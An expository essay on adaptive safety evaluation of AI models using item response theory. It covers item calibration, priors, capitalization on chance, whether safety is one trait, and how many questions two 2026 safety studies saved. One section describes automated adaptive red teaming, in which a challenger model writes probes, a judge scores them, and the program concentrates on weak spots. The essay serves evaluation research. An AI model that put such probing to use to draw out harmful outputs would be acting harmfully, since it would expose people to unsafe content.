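# Efficiency, bias and comparability in adaptive safety evaluations of AI models

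## What an adaptive safety evaluation is

In a safety evaluation, evaluators send prompts to an AI model and score its replies as safe or unsafe. An adaptive safety evaluation chooses each new prompt based on the model's earlier replies. Suppose two teams evaluate the same language model with HarmBench, a public benchmark of 400 harmful requests. The first team sends all 400 and reports the share that the model handled safely. The second team runs an adaptive evaluation. It starts with a request of medium difficulty, then sends a harder one if the model refused or an easier one if it complied. After a few dozen requests, the team stops and reports an estimate of how safe the model is relative to other models.

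Most safety benchmarks are exhaustive. They give every model every prompt and use a simple average as the score, as Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*. This method is easy to understand but expensive to run. AIR-Bench 2024 has 5,694 prompts, SafetyBench has 11,435, and running a modern suite of benchmarks once takes on the order of 100,000 replies. Many of those replies don't help distinguish between models, because almost every model passes the prompt or almost every model fails it.

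Adaptive testing is attractive because it skips such prompts. But two models tested this way have answered different prompts, so a tester can't compare them by their shares of safe replies. A model that refused half of a hard set may well be safer than one that refused most of an easy set. To find out, the tester needs a theory of how hard each prompt is. Researchers in psychometrics, the study of measurement by tests and questionnaires, have been developing such a theory since the mid-twentieth century.

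### Items, judges and the latent trait

In psychometric terms, an item is a prompt together with the rule for scoring its answer, and the item pool is the fixed stock of items from which a test draws. The item includes the scoring rule because the same reply can pass under one rule and fail under another. The judge is the person, program or model that applies the rule. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed eight benchmarks, each with the judge its makers prescribe. The judge is a string-matching program for AdvBench, a trained classifier for Do-Not-Answer and another language model for HarmBench.

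Which response counts as safe depends on the benchmark, and it is not always a refusal. OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless requests that look harmful, so it rewards helpful replies. WMDP's biology questions test knowledge that could help someone build a bioweapon, so a correct answer counts as unsafe.

A judge is also only a stand-in for the criterion evaluators care about, such as an expert's ruling on whether a reply breaks a stated policy. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two. A statistical model fitted to the judge's verdicts takes them as given, including any mistakes.

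Behind the verdicts, psychometricians assume a latent trait, written θ (theta): an unobserved disposition, such as readiness to refuse harmful requests, that the answers reflect. Each item in turn has two properties. Its difficulty, b, is the trait level at which a model has an even chance of answering safely. Its discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of a safe answer rises with the trait around that point. The two-parameter logistic model ties these together:

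P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The formula subtracts the item's difficulty from the model's trait level, multiplies the difference by the item's discrimination, and converts the result into the probability of a safe answer along an S-shaped curve. When trait level and difficulty are equal, that probability is one half. With a discrimination of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty answers safely 73 percent of the time, and a model one unit below does so 27 percent of the time. With a discrimination of 2, those figures are 88 and 12 percent, so a single answer separates the two models much better. With a discrimination of 0.5, they are 62 and 38 percent, and a single answer is not much better than a coin toss for telling the models apart.

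"Difficulty" here means how hard it is for a model to respond safely. A blunt request for bomb-making instructions is probably an easy item, since most current models refuse it. Even relatively safe models tend to respond unsafely to an item with a high b.

A simpler model would give every item the same discrimination. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this model and rejected it on all eight benchmarks. Within each benchmark, discriminations varied roughly tenfold. They also tried adding parameters for lucky guesses and careless slips. The guessing parameter improved the fit on one benchmark by one of their two criteria, and the slip parameter improved it on none. Two parameters per item are therefore a reasonable default for safety data, though this choice is based on how well the curves fit, not on an explanation of why models refuse.

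The scale has no natural zero, because adding 5 to every θ and every b leaves all the probabilities unchanged. By convention, the average test-taker has a θ of 0 and one unit is one standard deviation. A θ of 1 therefore means that a model is one standard deviation safer than the average of the models used to set the scale, which doesn't guarantee any absolute level of safety.

The formula also doesn't specify what the trait is. It assumes that one trait drives all the answers in the pool, and that once θ is known, the answer to one item gives no further information about the answer to another. A pool that mixed all eight benchmarks would violate the single-trait assumption. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models that do well on HarmBench tend to do poorly on OR-Bench-Hard (a correlation of about −0.7), because a model that refuses readily also refuses harmless requests. They fitted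 a separate θ for each benchmark.

### The testing loop

Computerized adaptive testing (CAT) uses this model to pick items one at a time. The items must first be calibrated, which means estimating each one's difficulty and discrimination from the answers of many AI models. The test then runs as a loop.

An adaptive safety evaluation starts with an estimate of θ, usually 0, the average. The program picks the item from the pool with the most Fisher information at that estimate, which means the item that would most narrow the uncertainty about θ. It sends the item to the model, the judge scores the reply, and the program re-estimates θ from all the answers so far. It then uses the new estimate to choose the next item from those remaining.

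In *Introduction to CAT*, the psychologist David Weiss gives an example with a pool of ten items. The test-taker's ability estimate starts at 0.0, where Item 6 is the most informative. The test-taker answers it incorrectly, so the estimate drops by a fixed step to −1.0, where Item 4 is the best choice. The test-taker answers that one correctly, the estimate rises to −0.5, and Item 5 comes next.

The fixed step after the opening item avoids a problem with the usual method, maximum likelihood, which picks the θ that makes the observed answers most probable. If every answer so far is wrong, a lower θ always makes those answers more probable, so the estimate goes to minus infinity. If every answer is safe, it goes to plus infinity, which matters for models that developers have trained to refuse. Both safety studies deal with this by assuming beforehand that θ follows a bell curve around zero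 and then taking the most probable value given the answers, which keeps the estimate finite from the start.

When to stop depends on what the test is for. Weiss (2011), in *Better Data From Better Measurements Using Computerized Adaptive Testing*, gives a rule for each of three uses:

- To measure everyone equally well, stop when the standard error of θ falls below a set value. A standard error of 0.25 gives a 95 percent interval of half a unit either way.
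- To sort test-takers into pass and fail, stop when the whole error band lies on one side of the cutoff.
- To detect change, test again later and stop when the new error band no longer overlaps the old one, or when it has become clear that nothing much has changed.

The pass-fail rule can keep a test going after the result looks obvious. In one record that Weiss reproduces, the cutoff was 1.0 and the estimate fell below it at the fifteenth item. The test continued to the twentieth, when the estimate plus its standard error (0.55 + 0.43 = 0.98) also fell below the cutoff. Spagliardi and colleagues use a cruder rule and stop after a fixed number of items. That makes costs predictable but leaves some models' scores less certain than others'.

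Because the loop selects items near the test-taker's level, strong and weak test-takers alike answer about half of them correctly, as Weiss and Şahin (2024) explain in *Computerized Adaptive Testing*. In a safety test with a well-stocked item pool, a very cautious model and a reckless one could therefore both fail about 50 percent of the items, and only θ would distinguish them.

These methods come from the testing of people. Alfred Binet's intelligence test of 1905 sorted questions by the age at which about half of children could answer them, and the examiner moved up or down depending on the child's answers. Frederic Lord, a psychometrician at the Educational Testing Service, developed the mathematical theory. His *Some Test Theory for Tailored Testing* (1968) described a test that selects each item based on earlier responses, to measure that person as well as possible. His later simulations,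 in *A Broad-Range Tailored Test of Verbal Ability* (1975), suggested that 25 tailored items did at least as well as 50 conventional ones. Computers made the procedure practical in the 1970s, and in 1984 Weiss and G. Gage Kingsbury described how schools could use it to decide whether a student had mastered a subject, assign grades and track change. Both 2026 safety studies cite that article for the loop they run on language models.

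### Choosing probes and inventing them

"Adaptive" has a second meaning in AI safety. A red team is a group of evaluators who search a system for vulnerabilities and ways to misuse it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes red teams' ability to tailor their tests to the specific system as a key advantage over benchmarks. In adaptive red teaming, a person or program devises each probe based on earlier replies instead of selecting it from a fixed pool.

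*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research, presents a recent automated example. One model, the Challenger, writes a probe, the model under test responds, and a Judge scores the response for severity and other marks of risk. The program keeps an average risk score for each category of harm. It picks the next category by Thompson sampling, a rule that favours categories that have produced high risk scores while still trying those with little data. The Challenger then writes a new probe, often by moving a benchmark prompt into a new setting. It is given recent results and told not to repeat itself.

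CAT and CART both send the model a probe, judge its reply, and use the verdict to choose the next probe, but they choose probes for different purposes. CAT selects items that the model has an even chance of passing, because those give the most information about θ. CART uses many of its probes where the model has already failed, because its purpose is to find more failures.

They also differ in how much is known about their questions. CAT uses calibrated items, so it can place models that answered different items on one scale. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the θ at which the predicted number of safe answers to the items a model received equals the number it gave, with each item weighted by its discrimination. Suppose two models each answered five of ten items safely, and all the items have equal discrimination. A model whose items all had a difficulty of 0 gets a θ of 0, and one whose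 items all had a difficulty of 1.5 gets a θ of 1.5. This comparison relies on what Wise and Kingsbury, writing about tests for people, call the invariance principle. It holds only if an item is equally hard for any two models at the same trait level, whatever their family.

The difficulty of a newly invented probe is unknown because no other model has answered it. If a red team breaks one model on its twelfth attempt and another on its thirtieth, the second model may be more robust, or the team may have had its best idea later that day. We can't tell which from the record of attempts. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a chapter of a textbook on measuring AI, compares ad hoc red teaming to examining a student with whatever questions come to mind.

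The textbook's method for building a common scale is to keep the attacks, run them on a panel of models, estimate their difficulty and discrimination, and use the result as an item pool. Spagliardi and colleagues did something close to this with 1,000 adversarial dialogues that human red-teamers had written for Anthropic. Of the 77 models in their data, 67 handled more than 95 percent of the dialogues safely. Old attacks can therefore serve as items, but many of them are easy for most models, and using a pool of known attacks does not replace the red team's work of inventing new ones.

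### Three purposes

People run adaptive evaluations for three purposes, and a method that serves one of them may be useless for another.

Ranking models is the least demanding use of an evaluation because only the order of the scores matters. An error that shifts every model's score by the same amount doesn't change the ranking. Spagliardi and colleagues judge their short tests by whether they produce the same ranking as the full benchmark.

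Estimating how often a model fails also requires specifying which prompts count. Given θ and calibrated items, the expected failure rate on a set of prompts is the average of 1 − P(safe) over that set, so the rate can change with the set even when the model stays the same. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, adds that a harm rate depends jointly on the model, the prompts, the way replies are elicited, the scoring rule and the assumed attacker. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues judge their tests chiefly by how well they recover a benchmark's average from a few items, but that average is not yet an estimate of failures in use. Red-teaming results are even further from such an estimate. Red teaming used to supply mainly qualitative findings, as Chouldechova and colleagues observe, but evaluators now increasingly compare systems by their attack success rates, the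 share of harmful goals for which an evaluation counts the model as having complied. Zhang and colleagues warn against reading their own counts as the frequency of failure in deployment, since their program deliberately concentrates on weak spots.

That concentration is useful to someone trying to find any failure at all. One reproducible example is enough to show that the model can produce a given harmful output under some form of pressure, however contrived the route. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. Kaur shows that when the output would be rare even in a model capable of it, a search is almost as likely to find nothing in a capable model as in an incapable one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cautions that the absence of identified risks does not mean the risks are low, and that red teams often miss flaws, particularly when they have limited access or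 resources.

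## Calibrating safety items on a small population of models

Calibration starts from a table with one row per AI model and one column per item. A cell holds a 1 if the judge scored that model's answer as safe and a 0 if unsafe. Evaluators don't know the models' θ values in advance, because the test is meant to measure them. If they did, they could fit each column separately by choosing the a and b whose S-shaped curve makes its ones and zeros most probable.

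Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used the standard solution to this problem, marginal maximum likelihood, which assumes that the models' θs follow a bell curve. The program starts with rough guesses for the item parameters. It uses each model's row to calculate how probable each value of θ is for that model, then refits every item's curve with those probabilities as weights. It repeats these two steps until the parameters stop changing. It then holds the item parameters fixed and finds the most probable θ for each model.

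*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) counts N + 2M parameters to estimate for N models and M items. For SafetyBench, where Spagliardi and colleagues had 29 models and 11,435 items, that makes 22,899 parameters. The data contain about a third of a million answers, but the estimates of an item's two parameters depend mainly on the 29 answers to that item. Estimating them more precisely therefore requires more models, while adding items improves the estimates of the models.

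Tests for people usually have many more test-takers than items, the reverse of safety calibrations for models. Veldkamp and Verschoor (2019), in *Robust Computerized Adaptive Testing*, describe an operational pool of 306 items that testers calibrated on 41,500 candidates, with a typical error of 0.02 in the discriminations. No one has that many language models to test, and the largest safety calibration so far, by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, has 192 models and 5,255 items from eight benchmarks. They dropped items that no model answered or that every model answered the same way, which left 5,067.

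Difficulty is much easier to estimate than discrimination. *Computerized Adaptive Testing: The Capitalization on Chance Problem* (Olea, Barrada and colleagues, 2012) simulated calibrations with known item parameters. With 500 test-takers, the estimated difficulties correlated with the true ones at 0.99, but the estimated discriminations at only about 0.73. Language models show the same contrast. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) calibrated a large knowledge benchmark on two separate sets of 500 models, and the two sets of difficulty estimates correlated at 0.99. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) split 102 models into halves, and the two rankings of items by discrimination correlated at about 0.61. The paper calls this strong agreement, and it is respectable for 51 models per half. But an adaptive test relies heavily on knowing which items discriminate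 best, and a correlation of 0.61 leaves a lot of room for error about that.

Counting models also overstates how much evidence there is. The 1,000 models in the MMLU audit included only 869 distinct checkpoints and 50 combinations of family and size. According to the audit, this is harmless for item parameters when there are a thousand models. That is less clear with 192, of which 36 come from Alibaba's Qwen line and several are dated versions of the same model. If closely related models share a quirk on an item, the fit treats their responses as independent observations.

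### Runaway discriminations and the priors that stop them

Suppose ten models have θ values of ±0.2, ±0.6, ±1.0, ±1.4 and ±1.8, and the five below zero all fail an item that the five above zero all pass. The best-fitting difficulty is 0, by symmetry. The probability of this pattern is about 3 percent with a discrimination of 1, 77 percent with 10, and 99.99 percent with 50. A steeper curve always fits better, so no finite discrimination fits best, and the program keeps raising the estimate until it reaches its iteration limit. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that their fits without priors hit this limit on most benchmarks.

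Perfect splits arise easily when nearly every model behaves safely. If only one model fails an item and that model has the lowest θ, then θ perfectly separates it from the models that pass. On a saturated benchmark, one unsafe reply can therefore give an item a very large discrimination estimate.

Items that barely discriminate have a different problem, because a tiny change in their estimated discrimination can move their estimated difficulty by several standard deviations. Fitting programs often write a(θ − b) as aθ + d, with intercept d, and then calculate the difficulty b as −d/a. With an intercept of −0.5, a discrimination of 0.5 gives a difficulty of 1, one of 0.1 gives 5, and one of 0.05 gives 10. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a single such item can dominate an average of difficulties.

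The remedy is a prior, a distribution of plausible parameter values that the analyst assumes before seeing the answers. The program maximizes the probability of the answers multiplied by the prior density of the parameters. Spagliardi and colleagues assume that the logarithm of the discrimination follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which puts the median discrimination at 1 and 95 percent of items between 0.14 and 7. In the example with ten models, raising the discrimination from 10 to 50 makes the answers about 30 percent more probable but cuts the prior density more than 700-fold. The product is highest when the discrimination is a little above 2.

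Spagliardi and colleagues use a normal prior for item difficulty. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also use a log-normal prior for discrimination, but they place the normal prior on the intercept, which remains stable when discrimination is close to zero.

To see whether their priors helped, they divided the models at random into two halves and fitted each half separately. They took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half and checked how much of it those items kept in the second, averaging over ten random splits:

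| Benchmark | Kept without priors | Kept with priors |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

Without priors, an apparent discrimination of 5 on AdvBench would typically turn out to be about 1.4. Fisher information rises with the square of discrimination, so such an item would carry roughly 8 percent of the information that its apparent discrimination implied. The priors help a great deal, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that the priors left most items unchanged.

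Still, retention is an imperfect measure when calibration uses priors. A prior strong enough to give every item the same discrimination would produce perfect retention without showing which items are best. It also matters how well the two halves agree on the ranking of items, and the 0.61 from the cross-lingual data suggests only moderate agreement at this scale.

A couple of hundred models may be too few to estimate a separate discrimination for each item. Separate discriminations had the better AIC, which applies a fixed penalty per parameter, on all eight benchmarks. Equal discriminations had the better BIC, whose penalty per parameter grows with the sample, on seven of the eight. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute the BIC result to the size of the penalty, because the fuller model adds between 200 and 1,318 parameters per benchmark, and they point to the tenfold spread in the fitted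 discriminations. That spread is good evidence that items differ in discrimination, but weaker evidence that the estimates can show which of two particular items discriminates better.

### Picking the luckiest estimates

An adaptive test selects the items that appear most informative, so it tends to pick items whose discrimination was overestimated along with items that are actually good. Psychometricians call this capitalization on chance. Errors in discrimination would do little harm if the test selected items at random, because overestimates and underestimates would roughly cancel.

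If a pool has 100 identical items, each with a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0, and calibration adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.3 to each discrimination, the ten highest discrimination estimates will average about 1.5. For a model at θ = 0, an item's information is a² × ½ × ½, which is 0.25 at the true discrimination and about 0.56 at the estimated one. The ten items therefore provide 2.5 units of information, but the program calculates 5.6. The standard error is one divided by the square root of the information, so the program reports 0.42 when the true value is 0.63. A test set to stop at a standard error of 0.42 would stop after ten items, although it needs about 23 to reach that precision.

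Much smaller errors can still make the selected items seem more informative than they are. Veldkamp and Verschoor give an example with 100 items whose true discrimination is 1.4 and whose estimates have a standard error of 0.05, with small errors in the other parameters. Picking the ten items that appear best overstates their information by 20 percent.

Wim van der Linden and Cees Glas published the pioneering study of this effect in adaptive tests in 2000. They varied the number of test-takers used to calibrate the items and recorded which items the test selected. According to Olea and colleagues, the test selected the less precisely calibrated items, those based on smaller samples, more often at every ability level. The effect was strongest for items calibrated on only 250 people. Changing the selection criterion or the method of estimating ability made little difference.

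Olea and colleagues then measured the error in reported precision by comparing adaptive tests with tests of randomly drawn items, using pools of 197 and 788 items. In the random tests, about half the items had overestimated discriminations, as expected. In adaptive tests drawn from the larger pool and calibrated on 500 people, more than 90 percent of the items did for some test-takers of mid-range ability. These tests overstated their information by about 30 percent across a wide middle range of ability, and by close to 40 percent at worst. Calibrating on 1,000 people reduced the overstatement to between 12 and 24 percent.

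The estimates of θ were less affected. For test-takers of middling ability, the actual error was about the same whether the pool had been calibrated on 500 or 1,000 people, and adaptive tests were still more accurate than random ones. But Veldkamp and Verschoor found that the error of a 20-item adaptive test was 6 to 17 percent larger with estimated parameters than with the true ones. Calibration error therefore makes an adaptive test somewhat less accurate, and the test's own standard error understates its actual error.

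Safety data look worse than these simulations on both conditions that matter, because the calibration samples are smaller than 500 and the item pools are larger relative to the tests. Olea and colleagues' highest ratio was 788 items for a test of 20, or about 39 to 1. A ten-item adaptive test from OR-Bench-Hard, a length that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried, has a ratio of about 130 to 1. No one has measured the resulting overstatement for safety items. The priors should reduce it, but I see no reason to expect it to be negligible.

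This does not undermine the accuracy figures in the two safety studies. Both studies calibrated the items on some models and checked the short tests against the full benchmark scores of others. An item that looked good by chance during calibration gains no advantage in this check, because chance results don't carry over to new models. The risk is to evaluators who rely on the program's reported standard error to decide when to stop testing or to conclude that two models differ.

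One partial remedy is to cross-validate the results, as van der Linden and Glas proposed in *Cross-validating item parameter estimation in adaptive testing*. Olea and colleagues describe a related approach that calibrates the pool twice and uses one set of estimates to choose items and the other to score the answers. The errors that got an item chosen then no longer inflate its score. This is practical with thousands of people, but with 192 models each calibration would have only 96.

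Another option is to ignore discrimination and pick the item whose difficulty is closest to the current θ. In Olea and colleagues' simulations, this almost eliminated the capitalization but made the estimates of θ noticeably worse. Starting with nearly random items and giving information more weight as the test goes on reduced the problem modestly without reducing accuracy. Veldkamp and Verschoor discounted the information of the most attractive items in advance, but gained less than they expected. In a 20-item test, the ordinary method had an average error of 0.80 and their robust version 0.82. Calibrating on more models would help more than any of these methods, as would a prior that keeps the item estimates from becoming extreme.

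### Recalibrating from adaptive answers

Evaluators will want to update a calibration as new models appear and items age. The answers that adaptive tests already produce are the easiest data to obtain for this, but the way these tests work makes those answers a poor basis for calibration. Glas, in *Item Parameter Estimation and Item Fit Analysis*, describes using them as common practice in tests for people. A pretest stage supplies the first parameters, and answers from live testing may then refine them.

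First, an adaptive test gives each item mostly to models near its difficulty, which makes the item's discrimination hard to estimate. If only models with θ between 0.8 and 1.2 answer an item with a difficulty of 1, their chances of a safe answer range from 45 to 55 percent when the discrimination is 1, and from 40 to 60 percent when it is 2. At a θ of 1.2, it takes about 400 answers for the gap between 55 and 60 percent to reach two standard errors. Models at −1 and 3 would distinguish the two discriminations with far fewer answers, since their chances are 12 and 88 percent in the first case and 2 and 98 percent in the second. An adaptive test rarely gives them the item, because their answers would add little information about their own θ.

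The table also has gaps, and which cells are empty depends on earlier answers. *The Effects of Mixture Distribution of Calibration Sample* (2014) lists both complications for adaptive field tests: items match the test-taker's provisional ability, and different people see different items. An analyst who judges an item's difficulty by its pass rate alone will therefore get it wrong. A hard item given only to cautious models may have the same pass rate as an easy item given only to reckless ones.

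Analysts often introduce another error by taking each model's θ from the adaptive test, treating it as exact, and fitting the new item's curve to those values. *Analytically Corrected Bayesian Modularization for Local Item Calibration* (2026) explains that this pulls the estimated discrimination towards zero. Some models that appear to be above the item's difficulty are really below it, and vice versa, so the change from failing to passing looks more gradual than it is. Selection has the opposite effect on discriminations, but there is no reason for the two errors to cancel on each item. A better method averages over the range of θs consistent with each model's answers.

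The safest approach is to collect some answers without adapting the test. Hirose (2025), in *Analytics of Adaptive Online Testing in Practice Over a Decade*, describes a mathematics practice system for Japanese undergraduates that treated every question as equally hard and assigned questions at random from April 2014 to August 2015. The 7,383 answers from that period filled only part of the table, but the gaps were unrelated to the students' ability, so the developers could estimate the parameters and then switch to adaptive testing. Van der Linden and Jiang (2020), in *A Shadow-Test Approach to Adaptive Item Calibration*, offer a more efficient scheme that hides new items inside live adaptive tests and chooses who receives each one based on how informative the answer should be about the item.

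This is easier with language models than with people, because a model can answer a whole benchmark without fatigue. The two 2026 safety studies used answers to whole benchmarks, so none of these problems affects their parameters. The problems would begin if evaluators switched to short adaptive tests, stopped running the full pool, and kept updating the item parameters from the new answers. Evaluators could avoid this by having a varied panel of models answer every item from time to time. The panel would have to change over time because, as Spagliardi and colleagues stress, the parameters are relative to the models tested and are not fixed properties of the items.

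### Whether safety is one trait

All of this assumes that the items in a pool measure one trait. For general capability, that assumption holds fairly well across benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. One factor, a hidden variable constructed to explain why scores rise and fall together, accounted for 75 percent of the variance.

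Safety benchmarks are less unified. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran a factor analysis on eight θs per model, one for each benchmark, using the 134 models with a valid score on every retained item. One factor explained 47 percent of the variance, two explained 69 percent and three explained 77 percent. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, based on the content of the benchmarks.

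| Factor | Benchmarks that define it | How those benchmarks judge replies |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB; OR-Bench-Hard in reverse | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Text-similarity score; trained classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | String matching |

Refusal strictness is the easiest factor to interpret. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two sets of harmful requests, rank the models very similarly (a correlation of 0.89). OR-Bench-Hard penalizes over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), so it measures the same factor in the opposite direction, and the scores partly cancel out when the three benchmarks are averaged without adjustment. Refusal strictness is unrelated to truthfulness (0.01) but overlaps considerably with contextual harm (0.65).

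The number of factors is less certain, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they cannot cleanly decide between two and three. Two tests favour three. An index of fit reaches 0.97 with three factors and 0.88 with two, against a conventional threshold of 0.95. Parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it explains more than the corresponding factor in random data, also keeps three. But a variant of parallel analysis based on principal components keeps two, and another common measure of fit does not reach its usual threshold with any number of factors.

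They also fitted models with one to four traits directly to the individual answers. Adding a second trait sharply improved predictions of how AI models left out of the fit would answer. A third trait added about half as much improvement as the second, and a fourth added only a little. The two-trait model had the best BIC. They conclude that at least two traits are well supported and that a third adds modest further structure.

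Another reason for caution is that the factors line up with the types of judge, listed in the right-hand column of the table. All four benchmarks in the first group use language models to score replies, and both in the third use string matching. Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful requests, is grouped with a test of truthfulness rather than with the other refusal benchmarks. These groupings could reflect differences in how the models behave or in how the judges score replies, and the data can't separate the two because each benchmark came with its own judge. The reversed position of OR-Bench-Hard is harder to attribute to the judges, since it uses the same type of judge as the benchmarks it opposes.

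Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, show how much judges can matter. They collected replies from 13 open models to the prompts of five harm benchmarks, then scored the same replies with each benchmark's scoring method. Changing the scorer moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did (a median standard deviation of 0.155 against 0.099). On one benchmark's prompts, its own scorer labelled 97 percent of replies unsafe, while the other four labelled between 12 and 45 percent unsafe. They treat the comparison as suggestive because it covers so few models. Repeating this experiment on the eight benchmarks would show whether the third factor still appears when the judge changes.

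Their results also raise doubts about treating each benchmark as a measure of a single trait. They compared how well scores for the same kind of harm agree across benchmarks with how well scores for different kinds of harm agree within one benchmark. If the categories measure something real, the first kind of agreement should be stronger, but it was in only four of ten categories. Benchmarks ranked models similarly on concrete harms such as fraud and adult content, but not on privacy, political campaigning or hate.

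Correlations between benchmark scores are unreliable when few models are tested. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared benchmarks for AI agents and at first found an apparent trade-off, in which models that were better at recognizing harmless records of agent behaviour were more willing to carry out harmful tasks. The correlation was −0.64 across seven models but +0.02 across 18. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

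The evidence that refusal and over-refusal are negatively correlated is stronger, because a correlation of −0.7 would have a standard error of about 0.1 even if the 134 models amounted to only 30 independent ones. Mixing the two kinds of item in one pool would distort the calibration. On a scale of refusal strictness, the chance of passing an over-refusal item falls as θ rises, so its discrimination should be negative, but the log-normal prior allows only positive values. The program would therefore estimate the discrimination of these items as close to zero, and an adaptive test would almost never select them because they would appear uninformative.

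## How choosing items saves questions, and how many it saves

An adaptive test saves questions by skipping those whose answers evaluators could have predicted. A model that has just refused ten hard requests will almost certainly refuse an easy one, so evaluators would learn almost nothing by sending it. Fisher information measures how much evaluators can learn from an answer, and it determines how many items a test needs.

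### Information and standard error

An answer helps to locate θ when the chance of a safe answer changes quickly with θ, and it helps less when the answer depends heavily on luck. In the two-parameter logistic model, the chance P of a safe answer rises at a rate of aP(1 − P) per unit of θ. The answer counts as 1 with probability P and as 0 otherwise, so its variance, the part due to luck, is P(1 − P). Fisher information is the squared rate divided by the variance:

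I(θ) = [aP(1 − P)]² / [P(1 − P)] = a²P(1 − P)

The product P(1 − P) reaches its maximum of ¼ when P is one half, which happens when the model's θ equals the item's difficulty. An item can therefore supply at most a²/4 units of information. Near P = 1, chance has little effect on the answer, but the curve is almost flat. The flatness lowers the information more than the reduced chance raises it, because the formula squares the curve's slope.

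Information adds up across items, and the standard error is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. For a model at θ = 1, three kinds of item compare as follows:

| Item | Chance of a safe answer | Information per item | Standard error after ten items | Items needed to match the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 2, b = 1 | 50% | 1.0 | 0.32 | 10 |
| a = 1, b = 1 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.63 | 40 |
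| a = 2, b = −1 | 98% | 0.07 | 1.19 | 142 |

Halving the discrimination quadruples the number of items needed. Keeping the high discrimination but making the items two units too easy is far worse. Ten answers to such items give a standard error of 1.19. This is larger than the standard deviation of θ across all models, which is 1, so the answers narrow down θ less than knowing only that the model belongs to the population.

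Precision also improves more slowly as a test goes on. With items of the best kind in the table, the standard error reaches 0.5 after 4 items, 0.25 after 16 and 0.125 after 64. Studies that require only moderate precision will therefore report much larger savings than studies that require high precision.

### What to measure the savings against

Adaptive tests for people typically need one-third to one-half as many items as a fixed test of the same precision, according to the Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook. Lord's simulations halved the length of the test, which is the smallest reduction in that range.

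The studies of language models report savings of 80 to 99.9 percent. Most of the difference from the savings reported for people comes from the baseline. Studies of people compare an adaptive test with a fixed test of equal precision, often a few dozen items long. Studies of language models compare a short test with a whole benchmark of hundreds or thousands of items, and accept some loss of precision. By that standard, drawing 100 items at random from a benchmark of 5,000 also saves 98 percent. Measuring what choosing the items contributes requires a comparison with the same number of random items, which both safety studies made.

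### Six safety benchmarks, ranked from a few items

Spagliardi and colleagues set aside ten models at random, calibrated the items on the rest, and gave the ten an adaptive test. They compared the models' ranking by θ with their ranking by full-benchmark score, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. They averaged the results over 70 to 100 such splits. For comparison, they also drew random items and ranked the models both by their share of safe answers and by θ. The table gives the better of these two random-item results at the test length where the adaptive test first reached an average correlation of 0.9.

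| Benchmark | Full length | Adaptive items for 0.9 | Adaptive correlation | Random correlation, same length | Longest test with an adaptive lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 38 |
| Anthropic red-team dialogues | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 260 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 63 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 234 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 9 |
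| SafetyBench | 11,435 | Not reached by 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 68 |

The 99.9 percent figure comes from AIR-Bench, where the adaptive test did much better than six random items. But 38 random items reached a correlation of 0.93, and using only 38 items already saves 99.3 percent of the questions. Choosing the items well saved at most 32 more questions per model.

Spagliardi and colleagues also report savings of 80 to 95 percent on the Anthropic dialogues, SimpleSafetyTests and WMDP. That range excludes HarmBench, where randomly chosen items did just as well, and SafetyBench, where the adaptive test never reached the target.

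The most instructive failure was on SafetyBench. At 19 items, methods based on item parameters were well ahead of random choice, with correlations of about 0.71 against 0.46. Random choice then overtook them and reached 0.9 at about 556 items, while the adaptive test had only 0.82 at 3,000. Scoring the random items by θ instead of by their average made no difference, so the problem was which items the adaptive test picked. One likely cause is calibration error, since only 19 models were left for calibration after the ten were set aside. Another may be narrow coverage, since a fixed subset drawn equally from four bands of difficulty reached 0.84 with 68 items, compared with 0.70 for the adaptive test.

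A short test can also reach a rank correlation of 0.9 while putting many neighbouring models in the wrong order. If it ranks ten models but swaps the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, it gets five of the nine neighbouring pairs wrong, and its rank correlation is still 0.94. Such a test can tell the safest models from the least safe, but an evaluator could not rely on it to choose between two similar models.

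### Eight safety benchmarks, scored from a few items

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues set the stricter target of predicting the full-benchmark score itself. They split the models at random 20 times, each time calibrating the items on three-quarters of the models and testing the remaining quarter. They used a regression curve, fitted on the calibration models, to predict the full score from a short test's results. At each test length, they put 100 random sets of items through the same procedure, so any difference in error comes from the choice of items.

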